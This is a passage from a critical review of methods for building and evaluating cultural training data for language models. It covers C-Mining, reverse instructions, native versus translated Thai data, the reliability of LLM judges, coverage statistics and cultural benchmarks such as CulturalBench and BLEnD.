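Wang and colleagues report improvements of up to 6%, the result for Singapore. Compared with the control, training on a country's own data raised scores by 5.7 points for Singapore, 2.8 for the Philippines and 1.6 for the United States. Most of the Philippine gain only offsets a drop caused by the general instructions, and the final score is just 0.6 points above the model's score before any tuning.

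Training on American material also raised scores on other countries' tests. The Singapore score rose by 2.7 points over the control, nearly half the gain from Singaporean material, and the Philippine score rose by 2.0 of a possible 2.8 points. This is surprising, since American passages can hardly contain that much about Singapore or the Philippines. The models may have become better at answering questions about places in general, or the differences may be partly noise, because Wang and colleagues averaged over five wordings of the prompt but describe only one training run for each dataset.

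The seed passage improved the answers. When ChatGPT-3.5 answered without it, the Singapore gain shrank to 1.6 points, and the Philippine and American models fell about 2 points below the control. But the passage can also lead to flawed questions. One published example from the Singapore set asks about the mix of cultures in Kuala Lumpur, which is in Malaysia, and refers to "the context", which the model isn't given in training.

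### C-Mining: looking for topics that stay within one language

Whoever writes a keyword list has to know what to look for. Zeng and colleagues' C-Mining method replaces the list with a geometric test. It uses a multilingual embedding model, which places texts from different languages in one space, so that the English and Japanese articles on apples should be close together. They hypothesize that ideas found everywhere mix across languages in this space, while ideas peculiar to one culture stay apart. Their example of a culture-specific idea is *jianghu*, the Chinese term for a world of martial artists and outlaws with its own moral code.

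They took three million Wikipedia entries in English and one million each in Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish. They discarded entries about dates, numbers and measurements, computed an embedding from each remaining entry's title and first paragraph, and sorted each language's entries into broad themes. They then applied two filters within each theme.

The density filter measures how isolated an entry is. For entry *m* with embedding **e**ₘ it computes the average distance to the five nearest entries,

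δₘ = (1/5) Σⱼ ‖**e**ₘ − **e**ⱼ‖,

and keeps the entry only if δₘ is below the median for its theme. This removes oddities and noise. It also removes half of everything, including any custom that has an article to itself and no close relatives.

The entropy filter is meant to remove lists and fragments. It splits an article into *n* paragraphs, computes the cosine similarity between every two of them, and divides each paragraph's similarities by their sum, so that they form a probability distribution *P*. The article's score is the average entropy of these distributions:

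H = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ.

The score is high when every paragraph resembles all the others about equally, which Zeng and colleagues take as a sign of a coherent text. But the highest possible score for an article of *n* paragraphs is log *n*, so longer articles can score higher. Two paragraphs that match perfectly score 0.69, while ten loosely related paragraphs, each with a similarity of only 0.2 to the others, score 2.06. As published, the formula therefore strongly favours long articles, and articles on little-known customs tend to be short.

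Zeng and colleagues then pooled the surviving entries from all six languages and clustered them again. They counted a cluster as culturally specific if it had at least five entries and more than 80% of them were in the same language. The entries in these clusters became the seeds. They gave the most central seeds from each cluster to a large model, Qwen3-235B, which wrote 50,000 question-answer pairs about them in multiple-choice, true-or-false and short-answer formats.

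Finding the seeds reportedly costs $11.20 for a million entries, compared with about $1,750 for having GPT-4o read the same text and over $50,000 for paying human workers five cents an entry. These figures exclude the cost of writing the questions afterwards. They also depend on GPT-4o's prices, and cheaper models can now do this kind of sorting. A keyword filter like CRAFT's also costs almost nothing, so this approach saves money only compared with methods in which a model or a person reads every entry.

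Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on C-Mining's 50,000 pairs raised its score on hard CulturalBench from 34.75 to 40.78 and on BLEnD from 77.12 to 80.94. Its score on Global-MMLU-Lite, a general exam in many languages, hardly changed, from 54.28 to 54.56. Training the same model on CultureBank gave 40.13 on hard CulturalBench, a difference of eight questions out of 1,228. C-Mining led CultureBank by less than half a point on two of the other tests. It was clearly ahead only on BLEnD, by about three points.

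Zeng and colleagues tested whether the seeds mattered by running the same question-writing pipeline on randomly chosen Wikipedia entries, this time with the larger Qwen3-32B. They also added two benchmarks. CultureScope covers several layers of culture in English, Chinese and Spanish, and SAGE tests how well models apply norms in complicated situations.

| Seeds | CulturalBench-Hard | BLEnD | CultureScope | SAGE |
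|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 44.62 | 82.63 | 82.07 | 95.01 |
| Random entries | 43.31 | 81.13 | 83.22 | 96.84 |
| Density and entropy filters only | 44.83 | 83.38 | 83.39 | 95.16 |
| All filters | 46.98 | 85.81 | 84.38 | 97.57 |

Comparing random seeds with selected ones is a good control, and few other groups have run a similar one. On CulturalBench and BLEnD, random seeds made the model worse and selected seeds made it better, so the improvement came from the selection. Random seeds gave half of the full gain on CultureScope and about 70% on SAGE. Those gains must come largely from practice with the questions or from the model that wrote them.

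Zeng and colleagues chose the 80% threshold because it scored best of the four they tried, and they do not mention setting aside separate questions for this choice. The final scores may therefore slightly overstate how well the method works. With a threshold of 40%, the smaller model scored well below where it had started.

The 80% rule also misses many customs that are specific to a culture but known everywhere. Ramadan, Lunar New Year and the Day of the Dead have entries in all six languages. If the embedding model works as intended, those entries lie close together and form mixed clusters, which the rule rejects. Yet these are the customs users are most likely to ask about.

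The rule also doesn't separate countries that share a language, so a Spanish cluster can mix customs from Spain, Mexico and Argentina. Cultures whose languages aren't among the six can enter only through what others wrote about them. Zeng and colleagues hope that the larger English sample brings in Indian and Arab customs, but English-speaking editors would then be describing them.

The rule probably also lets in material that has little to do with culture. Articles on minor German railway stations, for example, would form a cluster in one language. The method found more seeds in Chinese and Japanese than expected from its sample sizes. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to cultural distance, but an embedding model that tends to separate languages by script would produce the same pattern.

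In all six languages, professional linguists rated the seeds as more culturally specific than entries from CultureAtlas, an earlier collection based on Wikipedia. But concepts score higher on the rating scale if they exist in only one group and need explaining to outsiders. Ramadan would score low for the same reason it fails the 80% rule.

For *CultureSynth*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead decided in advance which topics to cover. They merged five library classification systems, including Dewey's and the national systems of China and Japan, into 12 main topics and 130 subtopics. GPT-4 then suggested narrower topics and, on average, over a thousand keywords per language. For each keyword, the pipeline retrieves Wikipedia pages in English and the local language and writes questions from the facts in them. The resulting test has 19,360 questions in seven languages, and the researchers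 did not fine-tune a model on it. A fixed scheme makes gaps visible, but this one is based on systems for arranging books, so law, medicine and applied science each get a main topic while family life and food do not. Native speakers judged about 84% of sampled questions to be culturally relevant, but only 67% of the Korean ones.

### Why translating English data is not enough

For most languages, the quickest way to get instruction data is to translate it from English. The usual source is Alpaca, a set of 52,000 general questions and answers written by a language model. The translated data still covers the same subjects as the English original.

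In an Alpaca example discussed in *X-Instruction* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the instruction asks for a word that rhymes with "fine" and the answer is "mine". In the Urdu version the two words become *theek* and *mera*, which don't rhyme, so the model learns something false about Urdu. *MIDB* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues) reports that a model trained on translated Alpaca named Spanish as a popular second language in Greece, which would be a good answer about the United States. In another translated pair, the instruction asks in Japanese for three common punctuation marks and the answer lists English ones.

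Liu and colleagues had language professionals repair 36,800 translated pairs in 16 languages, which took over 485 person-days, or about 76 pairs per person per day. Just over half of the repairs (52.7%) adapted the text to local culture and usage, for example by replacing foreign films and foods or unidiomatic expressions. Another 24.4% fixed mistranslations, which perfect machine translation would have avoided, and 22.9% fixed errors already in the English. The team then used the repaired pairs to train a model that makes such corrections automatically. The model can replace a Hollywood film with a Greek one, but the topics people ask about still come from Alpaca.

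The CulFiT method also uses translation, but the material it translates depends on the model's own mistakes. A generating model writes questions and reference answers from statements in CultureBank, CultureAtlas and CANDLE, and the model to be trained answers the same questions. The generating model then splits both answers into single facts, marks each reference fact as matched, missing or contradicted, and summarizes the faults in a critique. It translates all of this into relevant languages and back into English to check that the meaning survived. In training, the model is given the question, its own answer and the critique, and learns to produce the reference answer. After this and a further round of training on preferred answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 66.5 to 73.1 on CulturalBench. It gained more on a CANDLE test, from 72.4 to 81.2, but CANDLE was also one of the seed sources.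 Translating back catches wrong words, but it doesn't catch subjects that are unsuitable for the target language, such as the rhyme of "fine" and "mine" in an Urdu text.

### Reverse instructions

Instead of translating answers, one can start from a text that somebody wrote in the language and generate the question it would answer. Köksal, Thaler and colleagues, in *MURI*, call this a reverse instruction and used it to build MURI-IT, a dataset of 2.2 million pairs in 200 languages. Suppose that the text is an Arabic article about the Al-Azhar Mosque in Cairo:

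1. A translation model turns the article into English.
2. An English-speaking language model, Mixtral-8×7B, reads the translation and writes an instruction for which the article would be a good response, such as "Describe the history of the Al-Azhar Mosque".
3. The translation model puts this instruction into Arabic.
4. The Arabic instruction and the original Arabic article become a training pair, and the English article goes in the bin.

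Translating through English is necessary because few models write well in small languages. Translation can damage only the question, since the answer stays as its author wrote it. The model is therefore trained to produce whole native texts, not just short answers about a passage, as in much of CultureInstruct.

Köksal and colleagues drew 2.6 million documents from Wikipedia and a multilingual web collection. They removed hateful content, duplicates, and pairs whose question and answer were in different languages. They also removed instructions to summarise or translate, because the text these refer to is missing. About 1.72 million pairs in 194 languages remained. The rest of MURI-IT consists of 55,000 how-to articles from the website WikiHow and 455,000 examples from existing datasets, including 100,000 in English.

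The method works worst for languages with few resources, which need the data most. On a standard 0-to-100 scale for overlap with human translations, the translation model scored 52 to 59 from English into well-resourced languages, but 28.8 into the nine with the fewest resources. Translations into Bavarian, which has no standard spelling, mixed Bavarian with standard German. A native speaker judged that 60% of the Bavarian instructions were not proper instructions, compared with an average of 9% across 13 languages. MURI-IT has fewer than 1,000 examples for 33 of its languages.

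It is also unclear how much the native answers help. Köksal and colleagues trained mT5, an older model that covers 101 languages, on MURI-IT. It scored 36.0 on a translated version of MMLU, an exam in school and university subjects. The same base model scored 31.5 after training on reformatted language tasks, and 37.3 after training on about 25 million examples, many of them translated. A closer comparison used ten smaller languages and at most 15,000 examples for each. At classifying Bible verses, the model scored 36.3% after training on native texts and 35.1% after training on mostly translated data. But a judge preferred its written answers to human ones in 0.7% of cases after training on the native texts and in 3.4% after training on the translated data.

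Both figures are poor, and the test had a built-in bias. Its questions came from English, and the answers went through Google Translate before an English-language model judged them. Translation would hide most of what makes a text idiomatic. None of these tests measures cultural knowledge, so they can't show whether training on the Al-Azhar article improves a model's answers about Egypt.

Li and colleagues' X-Instruction leaves the generated question in English and pairs it with a native answer, which gave them 32,000 pairs in each of ten languages. They compared the result with translated Alpaca, using Llama-2-7B and questions in Bengali, Swahili and Urdu. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on native answers beat the 2023 ChatGPT in 55.0% of cases, while the model trained on translated Alpaca beat it in 28.1%, although Alpaca has more examples. This is stronger evidence for native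 answers, at least for the quality of the writing. Native text can also be wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate their method with an Urdu sentence stating that the words for "city" and "honey" sound the same, but the two words, *shehr* and *shehd*, end in different consonants.

### Native and translated data compared in Thai

The most careful comparison of native and translated data concerns Thai. For *WangchanThaiInstruct*, Limkonchotiwat, Tuchinda and colleagues (2025) hired Thai annotators to write 35,014 questions and answers based on documents from 86 Thai websites. Specialists in law, medicine and finance checked them and marked those specific to Thailand. The cultural content is therefore more about subjects like building permits and the Thai stock market than about festivals, and nearly two thirds of the training examples are about law.

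They trained three base models on translated data alone and on mixtures of the same size in which native examples replaced half of the translated ones. The translated data came from Alpaca and Dolly, a set of questions and answers that people wrote in English. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the dataset's own test questions.

| Base model | 30,000 Alpaca | Half Alpaca, half native | 15,000 Dolly | Half Dolly, half native |
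|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 42.2 | 22.2 | 39.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 | 55.1 |
| SEA-LIONv2-8B | 49.7 | 53.9 | 48.1 | 53.8 |

The Dolly columns are the fairer comparison, because people wrote both halves and the main remaining difference is where they wrote them. The gains are still large for Llama and Gemma but much smaller for SEA-LION, whose makers had already adapted it to Southeast Asian languages. Gemma's accuracy fell from 46.6% to 32.7% as the amount of translated Alpaca data grew from 10,000 to 30,000 examples.

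However, much of the gain probably comes from the similarity between the training and test data. Limkonchotiwat and colleagues made sure that questions from the same document did not appear in both sets, but the same annotators wrote both in the same style, with a reason after most answers. The advantage mostly disappears on the four other measures they used: a conversation test, language-understanding tasks, translation and text generation. With Gemma, the mixtures still won 23 of 24 comparisons, but they won only 11 with Llama and 10 with SEA-LION, no better than chance. These outside tests are largely translated from English, so they are poorly suited to measuring the benefit of native data.

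The comparison also doesn't show whether native data narrowed the gap between Thai-specific and general questions or raised both scores alike, because the published scores for the fine-tuned models combine the two kinds. Before any fine-tuning, nearly every model did worse on the questions specific to Thailand. Google's Gemini 2.0, for instance, answered 62% of the open questions about Thai matters correctly and 79% of the general ones. All of these scores also depend on GPT-4.1 as a judge, and its ratings agreed only weakly with Thai annotators' rankings of the same answers, with a correlation of 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement.

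## How the quality and coverage of a cultural dataset are judged

The Thai study used a language model to grade answers, and dataset developers often use one to grade the training data itself because reading it all by hand would take too long. At one instruction a minute, a person would need about three and a half working years to read all of CultureInstruct. To judge coverage, researchers mostly count countries and topics, and sometimes use a map that a computer draws from the texts.

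### The judge and the five students

Pham and colleagues had Llama-3.1-Instruct 70B rate each instruction five times on a scale from "Very Poor" to "Excellent", and kept the most frequent label. Llama rated 87.07% of the retuned Bonito's instructions "Excellent" and 55.57% of the original Bonito's "Average". To check these ratings, Pham and colleagues paid five graduate students to rate 234 instructions by the same guidelines. Llama's label matched the label most students chose in 166 cases, or 70.93%.

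This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a judge that nearly always answers "Excellent" will often match the students by chance. As a rough check, suppose the judge rated 87% of the 234 samples "Excellent", as it did overall. Then it gave 204 samples that label and 30 a lower one. The judge and the students disagreed on 68 samples, and the judge can have rated at most 30 of those below "Excellent". In at least 38 cases, then, the judge chose "Excellent" and the students did not.

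The students rated between 58% and 84% of the samples "Excellent". Even in the best case, the judge rated samples too highly, giving "Excellent" to more than half of those the students rated lower. A program that always printed "Excellent" would have agreed with the students on the same 58% to 84% of samples, and the judge's 71% agreement is in the middle of that range.

The usual correction for luck is Cohen's kappa,

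κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides handed out their labels at random, in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the assumption above, the judge's kappa is at most 0.41 and could be below zero. Large gaps between the two measures are common. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges with human ratings on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every one of them. An agreement of 85% on that test corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48.

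Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the judge's score itself, with a formula that also serves for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here *p* is the share of items the judge approved, *q*₁ is the share of good items it approves, *q*₀ is the share of bad items it rejects, and θ is the estimated true share of good items. If the judge approves 95% of the excellent instructions but rejects only 30% of the others, which is compatible with the counts above, its 87% approval rate corresponds to a true share of 68%. The students' labels would be enough to estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁, but Pham and colleagues publish only the total number of matches.

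Pham and colleagues also don't report how often the students agreed with each other. The judge would be about as good as a person if a typical student matched the majority of the other four only 70% of the time, but a poor substitute if the figure were 95%. The judge and the students should be compared with the same kind of label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) explains that a pooled human label is less noisy than any single person's, so a judge compared with the pooled label has an easier target than people compared with each other. Pham and colleagues also make a small mistake in writing that five raters cannot tie. This is true with two labels, but with five the votes can split two, two and one.

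The comparison between the two versions of Bonito is more reliable. To explain the change from mostly "Average" to mostly "Excellent", the judge would have to be much more lenient toward the retuned version. It may be somewhat more lenient, since that version learned from GPT-4o's examples and a language model may rate their style more highly. Still, the ratings are decent evidence that retuning helped, though only weak evidence that 87% of the instructions are excellent.

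### Faithful to the page or true of the culture

"Quality" can mean that an answer follows its source page, or that it is true of the culture. The published samples include every combination.

| | True | False or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| On the source page | Pho originates in northern Vietnam | African-American families often lack the habit of reading with their children |
| Not on the source page | Thomas Sankara fought corruption in Burkina Faso and died by assassination in 1987 | Saint Kitts and Nevis is known for its contributions to reggae |

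The judge rated both answers in the bottom row "Good". The page about Saint Kitts and Nevis mentions the country's small size and the 2007 Cricket World Cup but not music, and reggae comes from Jamaica. The judge's explanation still lists "contributions to the music industry" among the country's notable achievements. The students rated the answer about Saint Kitts and Nevis "Poor".

They rated the Sankara answer "Very Poor" because its source text is a single line naming an internet archive, and everything in the answer comes from the model's memory. The rating is right as a measure of faithfulness, but the answer is broadly accurate and training on it would do no harm. The essay on African-American reading habits is more worrying, because its instructions follow the page closely and would pass a faithfulness check. Faithfulness is a reasonable proxy for truth as long as people who know the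 culture wrote the pages, and no one can ensure that when a pipeline starts from billions of web documents.

Many instructions also contain no passage, such as the question about greetings at Hari Raya Aidilfitri. If the judge was given only the instruction, it could rely only on its own knowledge. The judge, Llama-3.1-Instruct 70B, is one of the models whose cultural knowledge Pham and colleagues wanted to improve. They also used it to rate the instructions' cultural relevance, and most of the data scored high on both relevance and quality. This result adds little evidence, because both ratings came from the same lenient judge.

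Stronger models also miss cultural mistakes. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice that models had written. One story set in Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop, where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Ten models then tried to find the errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 of 0.51 out of 1. No model caught more than 48% of the errors that the native speakers had found themselves.

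In *JuICE*, the six best judge models caught 38 to 69% of factual errors about a culture, but only 19 to 31% of cases where the answer left out something essential. CultureInstruct's answers are mostly short and factual, which makes them easier to check. But its judge dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the best models in *JuICE*, and even those missed many of the factual errors.

When the same models only had to decide whether a sentence contained an error, most were right 78 to 85% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time but missed three quarters of the faulty sentences. Its accuracy was still high because most sentences had no errors, which is also the problem with the 71% figure.

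Model judges also tend to err toward higher scores. *DIWALI* (2025) describes a test in which models adapted texts to Indian culture. Two small models used as judges rated the results higher for cultural relevance than five human raters did. The judges came from the same model families as some of the models they were judging, which may have raised their scores.

### Countries, topics and evenness

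Coverage can mean at least four things: how many countries a dataset mentions, how its content is distributed across topics, how evenly it covers different places, and how much it overlaps with other datasets. A dataset can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

Pham and colleagues count 183 countries in CultureInstruct, compared with 176 in CANDLE, 160 in NormBank and 113 in CultureBank. They don't publish the number of instructions for each country, and without it the count tells one very little. Here is an invented dataset of the same size that also covers 183 countries:

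| Country | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 41.9% |
| India | 90,000 | 20.9% |
| United Kingdom | 60,000 | 14.0% |
| Japan | 45,000 | 10.5% |
| China | 37,200 | 8.7% |
| 178 others, with 100 each | 17,800 | 4.1% |

Five countries account for 96% of it. Ecologists have the same problem when they count the species in a forest where nearly every tree is a pine, and they use a measure that would work here too. If *p*ᵢ is the share of country *i*, the effective number of countries is

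N = 1 / Σ pᵢ².

If all 183 countries had equal shares, *N* would be 183. For the invented dataset it is 3.9. Equal shares are not obviously the right goal, since they would give Tuvalu, with about 10,000 inhabitants, as much space as India. But the count of 183 countries can't be used to tell whether a dataset meets any goal for how space is shared.

Some topic shares are available for CultureInstruct. Religion and history are the largest topics, and social life is the smallest, at 4.35%, or about 19,000 instructions. That is less than half of an equal share among the eleven topics, though Pham and colleagues call the distribution well balanced overall. However, a keyword filter assigns the topic labels and would put a family's New Year dinner under cuisine, so some social-life content may be counted under other topics. To make up for the small share, Pham and colleagues added CultureBank's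 23,000 entries, which could more than double the amount of social-life data.

Judging coverage also requires a breakdown of topics by country, because a dataset could have plenty of material on religion and plenty on Bolivia but nothing on religion in Bolivia. Pham and colleagues do not publish one.

### The t-SNE map

Pham and colleagues plotted samples from CultureInstruct, CANDLE, CultureBank and the World Values Survey as points on a plane to show how CultureInstruct overlaps with the other three. They turned each sample into 768 numbers with the same embedding model they had used to remove duplicates, then used t-SNE to reduce those numbers to two coordinates.

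The method tries to keep neighbours together. For a text *i* with embedding **x**ᵢ, it gives every other text *j* a weight that falls quickly with distance:

pⱼ|ᵢ = exp(−‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where *k* runs over all texts except *i*. The program chooses σᵢ separately for each text, so that texts in crowded and in empty regions have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then computes similar weights for the points on the plane, in proportion to 1 / (1 + squared distance), and moves the points around until the two sets of weights match as well as possible. Texts that are far apart have weights near zero, so the method hardly cares whether they end up fairly far apart or very far apart.

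Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show how little one can infer from a t-SNE map. If the squared distance between two texts is 1 within a group and 4 between groups, adding 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104. Every text is then about equally far from every other, so the groups have almost disappeared. But the map can be exactly the same, because the addition multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction above by the same factor, which cancels out. They also prove that t-SNE cannot show a point as extremely far from all the others, however unusual the point is.

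On Pham and colleagues' t-SNE map of text embeddings, CultureInstruct covers the areas of the other datasets except for most of CultureBank's. They attribute this gap to a shortage of material on social life. That is probably part of the reason, but style may also contribute, because embeddings reflect it and CultureBank's entries all have the same format. The gap is still the most useful feature of the map. t-SNE is fairly good at keeping neighbours together, so a large area with only CultureBank in it suggests that CultureInstruct has few texts like those, though the map can't show how different the two sets of texts are.

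The rest of the map is weaker evidence. A dataset with more samples tends to take up more room, because t-SNE spreads crowded regions out, and CultureInstruct is almost twenty times the size of CultureBank. More importantly, area on the map doesn't measure cultural coverage. Texts about weddings in Laos and Cambodia, for example, would lie side by side, so the map would look much the same if someone deleted every instruction about Laos. The map also compares CultureInstruct with only three other datasets, so a custom that all four leave out doesn't appear as a gap.

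### The table of distances

Pham and colleagues also report the average distance from each topic in CultureInstruct to each of the other datasets. Literature is the topic furthest from CultureBank (141.12) and CANDLE (109.73), and festivals are furthest from the World Values Survey (133.31). They conclude that each of these datasets underrepresents the topic furthest from it.

The size of the numbers is odd. According to Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the public page for the embedding model, it scales every embedding to length 1. For two such embeddings,

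‖**a** − **b**‖² = 2 − 2 cos(**a**, **b**),

so they can never be more than 2 apart, while the distances in the table run from about 80 to 141. Pham and colleagues must have either skipped the scaling or, as seems more likely, measured the distances on the t-SNE map. In that case the numbers have no fixed meaning. Reading distances between groups off such maps is a common mistake in research papers, according to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025).

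Some of the distances also make little sense as measures of subject matter. Cultural norms have a greater distance from the World Values Survey (132.00) than cuisine does (116.19), although the survey covers norms and values and hardly any food. The low distance between social life and CultureBank (96.26, the smallest in that column) is more plausible.

The average distance between texts would be a poor measure of overlap even with the original embeddings. A varied dataset compared with an exact copy of itself would have an average distance well above zero, because most of its texts differ from one another. It would be better to find the closest match in CultureInstruct for each CultureBank entry and report how many entries have a close match. This would measure overlap, but not how much of the world either dataset covers.

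### Tagging 5.6 million items

Sahu and colleagues assessed coverage more directly by labelling the data. They used Command-A, an open model from Cohere, to tag 5.6 million items from ten datasets with a type of cultural content (if any), a place, a subject area and a task. A smaller tool identified the language. The table shows the share of items that Command-A marked as cultural in seven of the datasets.

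| Dataset | Use | Items tagged | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Alignment with user preferences | 61,900 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Instruction tuning | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Alignment with user preferences | 8,010 | 50.3% |
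| ShareLM | Users' conversations with models | 2,910,000 | 23.9% |

They describe a consistent decline from pretraining through the later stages, but the overall cultural share rises from 12% in Dolci to 18% in UltraFeedback before dropping sharply in OpenThoughts. It rises because mathematics, which is rarely cultural, makes up 42% of the tagged Dolci items and only 4% of UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback has a lower cultural share than Dolci in seven of the eleven subject areas. In the humanities and arts, for example, the share falls from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback.

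The large drop after pretraining is partly due to how the data were tagged. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole web pages but only the prompts in the later datasets, and a long page is much more likely to mention a holiday or a dish than a one-line question is. This difference probably doesn't explain a fall to 0.8%, but it could explain much of the fall to 12%. Later-stage data also need not be low in cultural content. People in many countries contributed to the Aya Dataset and PRISM, and at least half of the prompts in each are cultural.

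The place tags show that a few places account for much of the cultural material and most places have very little. Only one African, one South American and one North American country are among the top 50 in CulturaX. India comes first in both CulturaX and Dolci, in CulturaX probably because of the sampling. Sahu and colleagues took 100,000 English documents and 10,000 for each other language, so a country with many written languages is sampled many times, while Spain and all of Spanish-speaking America share one sample of 10,000. Of the cultural documents in Spanish, 32% are about Spain and 13% are about Mexico, though Mexico has more than twice as many people.

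When Sahu and colleagues added languages to each dataset one at a time, from the largest to the smallest, the number of different places covered kept rising, but the proportion of cultural items levelled off. They note that translated data doesn't bring the same gain in places. This suggests that an English-only dataset like CultureInstruct would cover more places by adding text originally written in other languages than by adding more English text.

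All the cultural shares depend on what counts as cultural, and people don't agree well on that. Under the tagger's instructions, a math problem about the cost of an Indian wedding in rupees is cultural, but a request for information about Mount Everest is not. The human annotators, who labelled 100 prompts per language, agreed only modestly on the type of culture, with the highest agreement for Korean, at 0.57. The tagger's agreement with their majority label ranged from 0.61 for Hindi down to 0.11 for traditional Chinese. These figures cover seven categories, and people might agree more often on whether a text is cultural at all. But the prompts all came from the Aya Dataset, so nobody checked the tagger on web pages, where the 65% comes from.

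Annotators find it much easier to judge whether a prompt depends on a particular place. Their agreement on this was 0.90 for English prompts and above 0.7 in most other languages. Counts of instructions per country would therefore be among the more reliable statistics to publish about a cultural dataset, but CultureInstruct lacks them.

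## Scores on tests of cultural knowledge

Pham and colleagues trained seven open models on CultureInstruct and tested their cultural knowledge with CANDLE, CulturalBench and EtiCor. Nearly every score rose, and they report that their best model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o by 13.07% on average. Researchers also use two other tests, BLEnD and NormAd. The five tests differ a good deal in what a model has to do to score well.

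### What the tests contain

CANDLE's 1.1 million web sentences describe countries, religions and occupations. Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (*Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, 2022) gathered 500 multiple-choice questions from quiz websites to show that the sentences were useful. One example asks which colour to wear to a Hindu funeral (white). GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, already answered 77.0% of the quiz correctly, including 92% of the questions on food and drink. Pham and colleagues do not describe their CANDLE test, but all the open models' scores in their main comparison are multiples of 0.2, which is consistent with a test of 500 questions. One score from a side experiment, 74.50, is not.

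CulturalBench exists in several easily confused versions. Pham and colleagues cite the first, which Chiu, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *CulturalTeaming* (2024). In one-hour workshops, 45 people wrote multiple-choice questions about cultures they knew, then revised them to be harder for GPT-3.5. The resulting 252 questions include one on what counts as vegetarian in India, with four options: avoiding meat and seafood, avoiding eggs as well, avoiding root vegetables too, or all of the above. The correct answer is "all of the above" because Indian vegetarians follow different rules.

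Nearly half of the questions in this version are about Chinese culture (80) or Indian culture (38). Some of its answers are also out of date. For example, according to the answer key, the Chinese government neither pays nor fines a couple for having a second child, but the government introduced a national childcare subsidy in 2025.

The later version, from *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions. Five annotators from the relevant place checked each question, and it was kept only if at least four agreed on an answer. In the easy form, a model picks one of four options, for example what Singaporeans use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). In the hard form, it judges each option separately as true or false and gets credit only if all four judgements are right. Guessing scores 25% on the easy form and 6.25% on the hard one.

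OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% on the easy form and 61.4% on the hard form, compared with 92.4% for people. Much of this drop could come from the scoring rule, which requires four correct judgements per question. A model that gets 88.5% of single judgements right, with its errors spread at random, would get all four right 61% of the time. But the easy form can be partly answered without using the question. Chiu and colleagues scored 40.4% on it by always choosing the option whose embedding was closest to that of the country's name.

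Results from different versions of CulturalBench are not comparable. Llama-3.1 8B scored 36.0% on the hard version, 48.81% in Pham and colleagues' experiment and 66.5% in the CulFiT experiment.

*EtiCor* (Dwivedi, Lavania and Modi, 2023) is a set of 36,347 statements about manners, collected from sources such as travel guides and government-aided websites. A model has to decide whether each statement describes acceptable behaviour in one of five regions. Pointing a chopstick at someone during dinner, for example, is unacceptable in East Asia. The regions are very large (Kuwait and Nigeria are in the same one), and some of the labels are doubtful. One statement about India, that yawning in public is impolite and one must cover one's mouth, is labelled "unacceptable". Still, the labels are regular enough for BERT, a small model from 2018, to learn. After training on other EtiCor statements,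 it reached an average F1 between 88 and 95 in every region.

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) built *BLEnD* to cover everyday life, which people rarely write about online. They asked people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" In the short-answer form, a model is right if its answer matches one that a local annotator gave. In the multiple-choice form, the wrong options are answers from other countries. On short answers, the models they tested averaged 79.22% for the United States in English and 12.18% for Ethiopia in Amharic. Language accounts for part of that gap, since for cultures whose languages have little text online, models did better in English than in the local language.

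*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can apply a norm to a situation. GPT-4 wrote its 2,633 short scenes based on the etiquette of 75 countries. In one, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. Asked whether this is acceptable in Egypt, the model should answer "no", because leaving a little food there signals abundance and appreciation. With each scene, the model gets the country alone, the country and a general value, or the rule itself. Even with the rule, the best models of the time scored below 82%, while two graduate students scored 95.6%.

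The test can mark a good answer wrong when the expected verdict is the third option, "neutral". In one scene set in Mexico, Alex shares lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly, but the rule is about complimenting food. "Neutral" makes sense when the rule is shown, and the students got 98% of such cases right. For a model told only that the scene is in Mexico, "yes" is also a good answer, but the test counts it as wrong.

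### Gains on CANDLE and CulturalBench

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training on CultureInstruct. OLMo is a model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Model | CANDLE before | CANDLE after | CulturalBench before | CulturalBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 72.20 | 79.80 | 48.81 | 59.52 |
| Qwen2 7B | 77.80 | 88.00 | 47.62 | 67.46 |
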